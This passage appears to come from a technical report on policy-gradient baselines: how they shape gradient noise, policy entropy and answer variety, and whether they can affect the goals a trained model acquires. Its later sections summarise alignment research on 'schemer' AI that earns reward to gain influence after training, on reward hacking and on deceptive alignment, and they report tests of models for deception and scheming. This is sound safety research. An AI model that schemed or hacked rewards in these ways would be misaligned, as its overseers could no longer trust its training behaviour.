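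Each method had only one run per model size, and the methods differed in more than their baselines, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a baseline. It does limit what we can infer from entropy curves in other studies. If two baselines lead to different entropy on the same prompts, the policies differ at least in how concentrated their probabilities are, but they may still prefer the same answers and solve the same problems.

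The success rate within many attempts reveals more about the range of problems a model can solve, but it does not measure the variety of its strategies. A model gets the same score for a problem whether it finds one correct solution or five, and a program that checks only the final answer also accepts correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues on reused data, the model whose answers overlapped more solved 66.7 percent of the 2025 AIME problems within 16 attempts, compared with 62.7 percent for the other model.

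## Whether gradient noise selects among equally rewarded policies

Several policies often earn the same reward. A program that checks mathematics answers, for example, gives a correct answer the same score however the model reached it. If the expected gradient favours neither of two behaviours, the noise in individual updates can still determine which one the model learns. The baseline changes that noise, so it could affect which of the equally rewarded policies a run reaches, even with fresh data and unmodified updates. Researchers have studied a similar effect, called implicit regularization, in supervised learning.

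### Implicit regularization in supervised learning

A large network can usually fit its training examples in many ways, some of which work better on new examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small random batch of examples, and the resulting noise can steer training towards some of these solutions. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes a set of animal photographs in which only huskies appear in snow. A network may learn to classify anything with a white background as a dog, but a batch without a husky in snow does not reinforce that mistake.

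Four papers from 2019 to 2021 each described a mechanism. In *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019), Blanc, Gupta and colleagues studied label noise, a random error added to the correct answer at every step. Label noise keeps changing the network's weights even after the network fits the examples perfectly. They proved that among the perfect fits, training is attracted only to those that locally minimize the average squared gradient of the network's output. When they fitted small networks to 12 points, the networks trained with label noise learned simple curves made of straight segments, while the results without it depended heavily on the starting weights.

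HaoChen, Wei and colleagues showed in *Shape Matters* (2020) that noise whose size depends on the parameters pushes training towards regions where the noise is smaller. In an image-classification test, adding label noise to large-batch training improved accuracy by around 15 percent, while adding noise of constant size improved it by only about 2 percent. They also noted that ordinary batch noise disappears once the network fits every example, so it can no longer change the parameters.

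In *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021), Damian, Ma and Lee extended the analysis of Blanc and colleagues beyond the neighbourhood of one solution. They proved that label noise acts like a penalty on sharp minima, where small changes in the parameters raise the loss steeply. The penalty's strength is the step size times the label noise variance, divided by the batch size.

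Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, did not need label noise. They showed that with small but finite steps, the average SGD run follows the exact gradient of a modified loss:

original loss + (step size / 4) × average squared length of the batch gradients.

Adding this penalty explicitly improved accuracy on new examples when the step size was small. The result applies to the average over many orderings of the batches, not to individual runs.

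*Learning the identity* (Arditi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) supports the mechanism in simple networks. It describes a network that multiplies its input by two weights and was trained to return the input unchanged. Any two weights whose product is 1 do this equally well, but the average squared gradient is 17 for weights of 2 and ½ and 8 for weights of 1 and 1. SGD first reached some pair with a product of 1 and then drifted to 1 and 1, or to −1 and −1, as the theory predicts. All these pairs compute the same function, so the noise selected among weights without changing the network's behaviour.

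Other work limits how far the idea applies. *Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) compared training that repeats examples with training that uses each one once. Noisier small-batch runs often ended at better solutions when examples were repeated, but low-noise runs did better at every number of steps when examples were fresh. Increasing the batch size partway through a noisy run soon brought its loss onto the same curve as that of a run with little noise from the start, and the two networks computed similar functions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that noise changed how long these networks took to learn each feature but not the order in which they learned the features.

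On-policy training is closer to the fresh-data case, because the policy generates new answers for every update. But Vyas and colleagues trained their language model to predict text, and that loss depends on the probability of every token, so models that behave differently rarely have the same loss, whereas policies that behave differently can earn the same reward.

### How the baseline changes the noise

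Write *g* for the log-probability gradient of the sampled action, as before, but now without the advantage. The covariance matrix of the update, which describes the size and direction of its noise, is

*C*(*b*) = E[(*r* − *b*)² *g g*ᵀ] − ∇*J*∇*J*ᵀ = *C*(0) − 2*b* E[*r g g*ᵀ] + *b*² *F*,

where *F* is the Fisher matrix. Summing the diagonal entries gives the familiar parabola for total variance. If every action earns the same reward *r*, the expected gradient is zero and the formula reduces to

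*C*(*b*) = (*r* − *b*)² *F*.

A baseline equal to the shared reward *r* therefore removes all the noise, and any other baseline leaves noise that grows with the square of its distance from *r*.

Gradient noise in policy-gradient training differs from the noise in supervised training because it comes from sampling the policy's own actions. The derivation by Smith and colleagues averages over orderings of a fixed set of batches. It does not carry over to policy-gradient training, where an update changes which samples come next.

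The noise also fades as the policy becomes deterministic, a fact that *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* uses in its convergence proof. With two tied actions, one of which has probability *p*, the variance of the ordinary gradient is (*r* − *b*)² *p*(1 − *p*). With a reward of 1 and a baseline of 0, it falls from 0.25 when the actions are equally likely to about 0.01 when one has a probability of 99 percent. The reasoning of HaoChen and colleagues implies that such noise should favour nearly deterministic policies, but not that it should favour one action over the other. For the natural gradient, the variance is (*r* − *b*)² / (*p*(1 − *p*)), which rises from 4 to about 101 over the same range.

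### A diffusion approximation and a test it fails

Theorists often replace a noisy algorithm with a diffusion, a continuous process that combines a steady drift with a random walk. For the policy gradient it reads

dθ = ∇*J* dτ + √(α*C*(*b*)) d*W*,

where τ is the number of steps times the step size α, and *W* is a random walk with normally distributed steps. The drift is the same for every baseline, so the baseline affects only the noise. The approximation keeps the mean and covariance of the updates and discards everything else about them. Lattimore, whose version keeps only the noise in the rewards, believes it is accurate but does not prove this.

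The two-action problem of Chung and colleagues, with rewards of 1 and 0, provides a test. They compared baselines at equal distances ε above and below the minimum-variance baseline. With more than two actions, such a pair has equal total variance but can still differ in the direction of the noise, because the two covariance matrices differ by

−4ε E[(*r* − *b*\*) *g g*ᵀ].

The diagonal of this matrix sums to zero, but its entries need not be zero. The two-action problem has only one parameter, so the mean and the variance are all that the diffusion can use. For the natural gradient, the log-odds of the better action follow

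dθ = dτ + √α × |ε| / √(*p*(1 − *p*)) d*W*.

The diffusion depends on the size of ε but not its sign, so it predicts the same behaviour for the baselines with ε = −1.5 and ε = +1.5. In the real algorithm, some runs with ε = −1.5 settle permanently on the worse action, but none with ε = +1.5 do.

The diffusion approximation also gives the wrong long-run behavior for each baseline separately. The standard formula for one-dimensional diffusions gives a long-run density for *p* proportional to exp(2*p*/(αε²)), which implies that the policy never settles on either action. With a step size of 1 and ε at ±0.5, the better action would have a long-run average probability of about 88 percent, but Chung and colleagues proved that the policy converges to the better action. The approximation is still reasonable for small steps over a limited time, but all baselines then give nearly the same path.

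What the diffusion leaves out is skew. In the earlier example with *p* = 0.1, the baseline with ε at −1.5 combined common small steps towards the worse action with rare large steps towards the better one, and the baseline with ε at +1.5 did the reverse. The average cubed deviation from the mean step, in units of the step size, is

ε³ (2*p* − 1) / (*p*²(1 − *p*)²),

which changes sign with ε. Dividing by the cube of the standard deviation gives the usual measure of skewness, which is ±2.7 at *p* = 0.1 and about ±32 at *p* = 0.001.

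Skew usually matters little in a sum of many independent steps, because the rare large steps occur often enough to balance the common small ones. Here, each small step towards the worse action makes the large corrective step less likely, and if the probability of the better action falls fast enough, the corrective step may never occur.

### Two behaviours that earn the same reward

The effect is easiest to see when the expected gradient is zero. Suppose two behaviours both earn a reward of 1 and start with equal probability, and training uses the natural gradient with a step size of 1. Sampling a behaviour that has probability *p* changes its log-odds by (1 − *b*)/*p*, where *b* is the baseline. The expected change in its log-odds is zero for every baseline.

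With a baseline of 0, the first sample raises the chosen behaviour's log-odds by 2 and its probability from 50 to 88 percent. A second sample of the same behaviour raises the probability to 95.8 percent, and a third raises it to 98.5 percent. The probability that a run takes only the first behaviour forever is therefore 0.5 × 0.88 × 0.958 × 0.985 × …, or about 41 percent, and the probability that it takes only the second is the same.

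The remaining 18 percent of runs sample both behaviours before settling on one. After any update, the behaviour just sampled has a probability of at least 88 percent, and the run has at least an 82 percent chance of never switching again. Every run therefore ends on a single behaviour with probability one, and half of the runs end on each.

With a baseline of 1, every advantage is zero and the policy stays at even odds. With a baseline of 2, the variance is the same as with a baseline of 0, but sampling a behaviour makes it less likely.

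| Baseline | Expected move | Variance at even odds | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | Every run settles on one behaviour |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Both behaviours stay at 50 percent |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | No run settles |

With a baseline of 2, the policy can still favour one behaviour for a long time. If the other behaviour has a probability of 1 percent and the policy samples it, that behaviour's log-odds fall by 100. The policy then returns after roughly 100 steps.

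The starting policy affects which behaviour a run settles on. If the first behaviour starts with a probability of 73 percent, about 64 percent of runs with a baseline of 0 end up permanently taking only that behaviour, and 24 percent take only the other. The effect of the noise is thus closer to a random draw weighted by the starting policy than to the preference for simple or flat solutions in supervised learning.

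*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) uses a different diffusion, taken from population genetics, to explain why language models lose variety. It adds zero-mean noise to the probabilities instead of the preferences, so equally correct answers drift at random until only one or a few remain. Applied to the two tied behaviours, this model correctly predicts that runs settle with a baseline of 0 but wrongly predicts the same with a baseline of 2. The diffusion in the preferences wrongly predicts that runs don't settle with a baseline of 0. The noise in the population-genetics model also doesn't depend on the rewards or the baseline, so the model predicts drift with a baseline of 1, when the policy doesn't move at all.

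Under the ordinary gradient, no run settles permanently if the baseline is constant and different from 1. The changes in log-odds average zero and never exceed a fixed size, so by a standard theorem the log-odds either converge or keep swinging between arbitrarily high and arbitrarily low values. They cannot converge here, because the steps do not shrink to zero at any finite log-odds. But the swings get slower, and after *t* steps the rarer behaviour typically has a probability of order 1/*t*. A developer who stops a long run will therefore usually find a policy that strongly favours one behaviour, although more training could reverse the preference.

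### Ties between correct answers while some answers are wrong

In language-model training, correct answers usually all earn the same reward, which is higher than the reward for wrong ones. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, point out that any policy that gives only correct answers earns the maximum reward, whether it uses one solution or many. They argue that training still reduces the variety of solutions, because it reinforces a solution more when the policy samples it more often.

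Part of this effect would occur without gradient noise. In Lochab and colleagues' derivation, the expected change in the log ratio of two correct answers' probabilities is proportional to the difference between those probabilities and to the advantage of a correct answer. With the average reward as the baseline, their formula matches the exact softmax gradient, which is the same for every baseline.

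In the earlier example, a model gives one correct solution 40 percent of the time, another 20 percent, and a wrong answer otherwise. If each answer has its own preference parameter, with θ₁ and θ₂ for the two correct solutions, the exact ordinary gradient keeps exp(−θ₁) − exp(−θ₂) constant. When the error rate has fallen to 1 percent, the first solution is about eight times as likely as the second. The exact natural gradient would keep the ratio at two to one. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's equations follow the natural gradient, which explains why they find no expected drift between correct answers.

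If the two solutions start out equally likely, the exact gradient keeps them equal, so only noise can make one more likely than the other. The next table shows the variance of the change that one sample makes to the difference between their preferences, under the ordinary gradient with a step size of 1.

| Baseline | 40 percent errors | 5 percent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Average reward | 0.096 | 0.0024 |
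| Average reward, with division by the standard deviation | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

With a baseline of 1, only wrong answers cause updates, and each update raises the probability of both correct solutions equally, so they stay equally likely in every run. With a baseline of 0, each correct answer raises the probability of the sampled solution relative to the other, and the expected gradient widens the gap as long as the policy still makes errors. The baseline can therefore affect variety in strictly on-policy training. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that training only on wrong answers preserved more variety, although their reuse of data could also explain this.

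The table also suggests that the usual group mean leaves little of this noise once a model rarely fails. A group with only correct answers causes no update. Dividing by the standard deviation restores some of the noise but also enlarges the expected update. In a neural network, updates from other prompts can still disturb the balance between two solutions, because all prompts share weights.

Lochab and colleagues tested their account on a small softmax policy with three correct outputs. When the outputs started out equally likely, GRPO amplified whichever one the early samples happened to favour, until the policy collapsed onto it. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) states a theorem that REINFORCE and GRPO concentrate, with probability one, on a single action among several good ones. The theorem's setting also includes a bad action. When there are only two tied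 actions, the swings described above rule out such a result for ordinary REINFORCE with no baseline.

Lochab and colleagues also trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters with a penalty for uneven use of correct answers. On the 2024 AIME, the penalty raised the success rate within 64 attempts by up to 10 percentage points. The improvement shows that training can preserve more variety, but not that noise caused the loss of variety, because the penalty changes the expected gradient.

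### Direct evidence on generalization

There is very little direct evidence on whether policy-gradient noise affects how policies behave in new situations. No published experiment appears to have varied this noise through the baseline while keeping the expected update fixed, and then tested the resulting policies on tasks they weren't trained on.

The nearest studies address other questions. *Analyzing the Variance of Policy Gradient Estimators for the Linear-Quadratic Regulator* (2019) measured how randomness in the actions affects REINFORCE on a simple control problem. This randomness seemed to affect performance through more than the variance of the gradient. The paper leaves separating the effects on exploration, regularization and gradient size to future work.

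*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck* (2019) examines noise added inside a network to improve generalization. Such noise leaves the training examples unchanged in supervised learning, but in reinforcement learning it can make the policy take bad actions and end episodes early, which worsens the data as well as making the gradient noisier. A benefit found in supervised learning may therefore not carry over to reinforcement learning.

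The tied examples also show why a direct test would need many runs. With a baseline of 0, a run is equally likely to settle on the first behaviour or the second. To detect a preference for behaviours that generalize in a particular way, researchers would have to compare how often runs settle on each behaviour under each baseline.

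## What this means for arguments about the goals training instils

How a trained system behaves in new situations depends partly on the goals it has learned. Some researchers try to predict those goals from the behaviours that training rewards on average, and others from the individual updates in a training run. A baseline changes the individual updates but not their average, so the first approach suggests that it cannot affect a system's goals, while the second suggests that it can.

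### Reasoning from what training rewards

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) describe an AI as a collection of "cognitive patterns", computations that influence its actions. Reinforcement learning gives more influence to patterns that lead to higher-reward actions. To predict which patterns will drive a trained system, they ask which ones would do most to cause their own selection. They then adjust for other factors, such as how simple a pattern is and what the model learned in pretraining. They compare this method to Bayesian inference, with the other factors as the prior.

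In their basic model, three kinds of motivation fit training equally well. A system might pursue reward, or something closely tied to it. It might be a "schemer", which has some long-term goal and earns reward only to gain influence after training. Or it might have a patchwork of narrower drives that together produce high-reward behaviour.

This reasoning hardly depends on the details of the algorithm. Mallen and Shlegeris explain in a footnote that simple policy-gradient methods reinforce actions in proportion to reward, and that the extra complexity of standard versions "doesn't change the picture". But they accept that exploration matters. Many current models probably don't learn some kinds of reward hacking (earning reward in unintended ways) that training would have reinforced, because they never try them during training.

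### Reasoning from the updates in a run

Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". If a robot gets a reward whenever it throws away trash, the updates strengthen whatever led it to do so, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. This doesn't necessarily make the robot want reward. Turner also dismissed convergence theorems as a guide to real agents, because the theorems assume far more exploration than any real agent could survive.

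Turner corrected the essay in November 2022. The original version said that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, which is not true of policy-gradient methods in general, because what an update strengthens also depends on the baseline. In the three-armed bandit, for example, the same reward made an arm more likely under one baseline and less likely under another.

Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, made a similar point about the mechanism. The reward is a number that the training program uses to change the model's parameters, and the model never receives it. Ringer compared training to breeding the dogs that sit on command, rather than giving a dog biscuits for sitting. This is a selection argument, so the two approaches overlap. A commenter on Ringer's essay cautioned against thinking only about selection and ignoring how gradient descent reaches its result.

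### Path dependence

Which approach is more useful depends on how much the course of training affects the outcome. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, distinguished high path dependence, where different training runs can produce very different models, from low path dependence, where similar training processes all arrive at essentially the same simple solution.

Hubinger cited evidence for both high and low path dependence. Several copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same data, generalized very differently, and repeated reinforcement-learning runs often differ in whether they succeed. But some networks trained on arithmetic perform poorly for a long time and then all learn the exact algorithm. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence in general but considered high path dependence especially common in reinforcement learning. Mallen and Shlegeris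 concede that their model would not help much if path dependence were strong.

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of training. This definition covers two effects of a baseline. Runs with the same baseline may end with different behaviour by chance, as can happen with the natural gradient. It is also possible that runs with the same baseline all end with similar behaviour, but that this behaviour differs from that of runs with another baseline, as can happen when a low baseline pulls the policy towards old data. Repeating a run with new random seeds would reveal only the chance variation.

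### The argument that baselines cannot matter

None of these authors sets out an argument about valid baselines and goals in full, but their approaches suggest one on each side. The argument that baselines cannot matter would run as follows:

1. At any given policy, the expected update is the same under every baseline.
2. Training produces the same network as it would if every update were the expected one.
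3. A system's goals depend only on its final network.
4. Therefore, the baseline cannot affect the system's goals.

Premise 3 is hard to dispute for a system without a lasting memory. Premise 1 holds for fresh data and unmodified updates. Most of the disagreement is about premise 2, which has two possible defences.

According to the small-step argument, if runs under every baseline stay close to the same path, they produce nearly the same network, which will usually behave in nearly the same way even in situations that never came up in training.

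The other defence relies on theorems showing that training runs eventually reach the best policy. These theorems guarantee only that the runs end up with the same behaviour in the training situations. Two networks can behave identically in those situations and differently everywhere else, so this defence does not establish premise 2 even when all its conditions hold.

| Condition | What depends on it | Does it hold in practice? |
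|---|---|---|
| Fresh data, unmodified updates | Premise 1 | Often not, because trainers reuse batches, clip updates and use adaptive optimizers |
| Small steps | Small-step defence | Probably a fair approximation for common behaviours |
| Long training | Long-run defence | Not reliably, since a run can stop on a plateau |
| One best policy | Long-run defence | Rarely for language models, because many different answers earn full reward |
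| Continued sampling of every behaviour | Long-run defence | Not for very rare behaviours |

### The argument that baselines can matter

The opposite argument starts from individual updates:

1. Each update changes which behaviours the policy samples next.
2. The baseline determines which of the sampled behaviours an update strengthens, and by how much.
3. Therefore, the baseline can determine which behaviours a run repeats and which it stops trying.
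4. The behaviours a run repeats shape the goals that the network learns.
5. Therefore, the baseline can affect those goals.

Premises 1 and 2 describe the algorithm. Chung and colleagues proved premise 3 for small bandits with the natural gradient. For the ordinary gradient, the evidence mainly concerns finite runs with large step sizes. Premise 4 is close to Turner's view and is plausible, but no one has tested it by changing a baseline.

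The conclusion is also weak because it does not identify any goal that a given baseline would favour. In the earlier example of two equally rewarded behaviours, chance and the starting policy determined which one a run with a low baseline converged to. A low baseline might therefore preserve the starting model's tendencies and make runs differ more from one another, without favouring any type of goal.

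*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* (Turner and Einhorn, 2023) connects the reference level to a system's motivations. It proposes replacing the value baseline with an estimate of the sampled action's own value. Once that estimate is accurate, the action's advantage is zero and the updates stop. If two completions earn rewards of 1 and 0.5 and start out equally likely, the policy settles at about 62 and 38 percent, whereas ordinary training would move towards always choosing the better one. Turner speculated that this could preserve a wider range of motivations, including some that involve caring about humans.

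The proposal breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the sampled action, so it changes the expected update and is not evidence about valid baselines. A small model trained this way on the prisoner's dilemma did not collapse onto one strategy but seemed to drift slowly towards choosing at random. One commenter objected that some behaviours should disappear completely, and gave the example of a robot that gets a reward of 0.1 for shelving a box and −10 for possibly injuring a coworker. If the two actions start out equally likely, the proposal would leave the robot choosing the dangerous one about once in 24,000 times.

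### Whether large batches average the noise away

A defender of the small-step argument can reply that language-model training uses thousands of samples per update, which leaves little noise for a baseline to change. This is a good reply for common behaviours. If the policy shows a behaviour 10 percent of the time, a batch of 4,096 samples averages about 410 examples of it, with a standard deviation of 19.

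It is weaker for rare behaviours. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, the chance that a batch contains no examples is

(1 − 0.0001)^4,096 ≈ 0.66.

The behaviour is therefore absent from about 66 percent of batches. If it can occur on only 1 percent of prompts, with a probability of 1 in 10,000 on each, it is absent from 99.6 percent of batches.

One batch without the behaviour does little harm if the policy changes slowly, because 100 batches would still contain about 41 examples of it. The danger is that the behaviour becomes rarer before the policy first samples it. The next table gives the chance that a run never samples the behaviour if its probability starts at 1 in 10,000 and falls by a fixed percentage after each batch without it.

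| Fall per batch | Chance that the run never samples it |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 2 in 10¹⁸ |
| 10% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 44% |

A behaviour can become rarer without any update against it. Suppose a softmax policy has two common behaviours that start out equally likely, and training makes one 99 times as likely as the other. A third, rare behaviour whose own preference stays the same then falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 50,000. That shift normally takes many updates, so a 50 percent fall per batch would require unusually large steps. For a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000, small steps and large batches together probably make the noise unimportant.

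Chance still affects much rarer behaviours, however small the steps are. If a behaviour's probability stays at 1 in 10 million, about 66 percent of runs with 1,000 such batches never sample it.

The baseline affects how much reinforcing a rare behaviour depends on sampling it. Suppose the rare behaviour earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. In a softmax bandit with a baseline of 0, the behaviour becomes more likely only when the policy samples it. With a baseline of 0.9, 90 percent of its expected gain comes from failures, because penalizing each failure slightly raises the probability of every alternative. These small gains arrive steadily, in every batch. In a language model, however, failures take many forms and all answers share weights, so the noise from penalizing failures could easily exceed the gains.

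### How much the starting probability matters

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, measured how a behaviour's starting probability affects the result of reinforcement learning. They trained models to produce an exact film quotation, rewarding only success. Before this training, they fine-tuned one copy of each model to make the quotation more likely and another to suppress it. The table shows how often the original models and the copies made more likely to produce the quotation did so before and after reinforcement learning.

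| Model | Original | Raised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% → 0.71% | 7.96% → 92.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.04% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% → 99.9% | 28.75% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% → 0% | 42.8% → 100% |

All the suppressed copies stayed at zero. So the starting probability determined whether training made the behaviour almost universal or left it rare. When Zhu and colleagues trained a model with the equivalent of baselines from 0 to 1, its single-attempt accuracy on MATH varied by less than 3 percentage points. The experiments are too different to compare precisely, but they suggest that what a model already does can matter far more than the baseline.

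A low starting probability does not always prevent training from making a behaviour common. When Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for similar text, the original Qwen3-1.7B produced the quotation 48.8 percent of the time after training. They also trained a model on a single competition mathematics problem that it initially solved 3.9 percent of the time. Rewarding only the correct answer raised this to 10.2 percent, while rewarding intermediate steps raised it to 92.2 percent.

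In another experiment from the same paper, which bears more directly on noise, Clay and colleagues trained OLMo 3 models with random rewards between 0 and 1, using only fresh samples. Because the rewards were unrelated to the answers, the expected policy gradient was zero under any valid baseline. Yet when a model was trained on 100 mathematics prompts, its GSM8K score fell from 86 to about 32 percent within 400 steps, while its scores on general knowledge and instruction following fell by only 2 or 3 points. With 10,000 varied prompts, scores collapsed on all three tests.

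Noise can therefore change a language model's behaviour considerably when no useful signal counteracts it, although clipping or other modifications could also have contributed. Clay and colleagues did not vary the baseline. In theory, doing so would change the amount of noise, since the average squared advantage for such rewards is 1/12 with the mean as the baseline and 1/3 without one. The experiment shows damage to a model's abilities but no sign that noise favours particular goals.

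### A changed policy and a changed goal

A policy can change without the goals changing. A model that always uses algebra and one that often uses geometry have different policies, but may share the goal of solving the problem. Evidence that baselines affect entropy or the variety of answers therefore shows a change in policy, but not necessarily in goals.

Goals can also differ when the policies look the same in training. Ringer discusses an experiment in which an agent trained on levels of the video game CoinRun where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. Running right and seeking the coin had led to the same actions and rewards throughout training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) makes the same point about more capable systems, in which wanting reward and wanting long-term power could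 produce identical behaviour in training and very different behaviour after it.

As long as two goals lead to the same actions, the advantages are the same for both, whatever the baseline. A baseline could then only indirectly influence which goal the network learns, for example by changing the noise in its weights or through layers that the policy shares with a critic.

A baseline can more directly affect which goal the agent learns if training includes situations where the goals conflict. Suppose that the coin is on the left in 1 of every 10,000 levels. Those levels keep appearing at the same rate whatever the policy does, unlike a rare behaviour, which can disappear. But an agent that is almost certain to run right may never try going left when such a level appears. A baseline that made the agent commit to running right more slowly would give it more chances to discover that the coin earns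 the reward.

### Experiments outside the training task

No published experiment appears to have varied only the baseline and then tested which goals the system had learned. The closest studies compare how much models forget other tasks.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared GRPO with baseline-free REINFORCE. They trained each model on one task and measured its average loss of accuracy on others, including two sets of safety tests. In the table, a negative loss means the model improved.

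| Model and training task | No baseline: gain, loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain, loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 17.8, 7.7 | 18.4, 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 8.6, −0.1 | 14.6, −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 7.5, −0.8 | 60.4, −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 5.7, 2.9 | 17.0, 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 6.4, −0.6 | 8.4, 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 11.9, −0.1 | 29.2, −0.3 |

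Chen and colleagues concluded that both methods cause little forgetting, and that learning from the model's own samples explains this better than how the algorithm computes advantages. Four of the six rows fit that conclusion. But after training on instructions, both models lost more without a baseline. In those four rows, the models without a baseline also learned less, which could itself limit forgetting. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, so the methods differ in more than the baseline. An average over several tasks could also hide opposite changes in safety and ability.

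*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) made a similar comparison on science questions. One version used GRPO, and the other learned only from correct answers, which is in effect a baseline of 0. Both retained about the same performance on unrelated tests. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites this as evidence that penalizing wrong answers has "no discernible effect", but the comparison covered only one task and one small model.

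Shenfeld and colleagues also present a theorem that would support the first argument. Under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with rewards of 0 and 1 converges to whichever of the best policies is closest to the starting policy in KL divergence. If this were true of every run, the choice of baseline would not affect where training converges. But the closest policy would keep the starting ratio between the probabilities of two correct solutions. As the previous section showed, the exact softmax gradient widens any gap between those probabilities, and noise can eliminate one of the solutions. The theorem therefore describes an idealized update that real runs follow only approximately.

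These experiments measure what models can still do, which is only loosely related to what they pursue. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) shows what a more suitable test could look like. The researchers replaced 5 percent of the training data with tasks that reward beneficial traits, kept the amount of computation the same, and gave the resulting model 53 tests of behaviours such as deception and scheming. It did better than the comparison model on 44 of them, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. A similar test of baselines would keep the data and rewards the same and change only the baseline. It would also need many runs per baseline, because the baseline might change how often runs acquire each goal.
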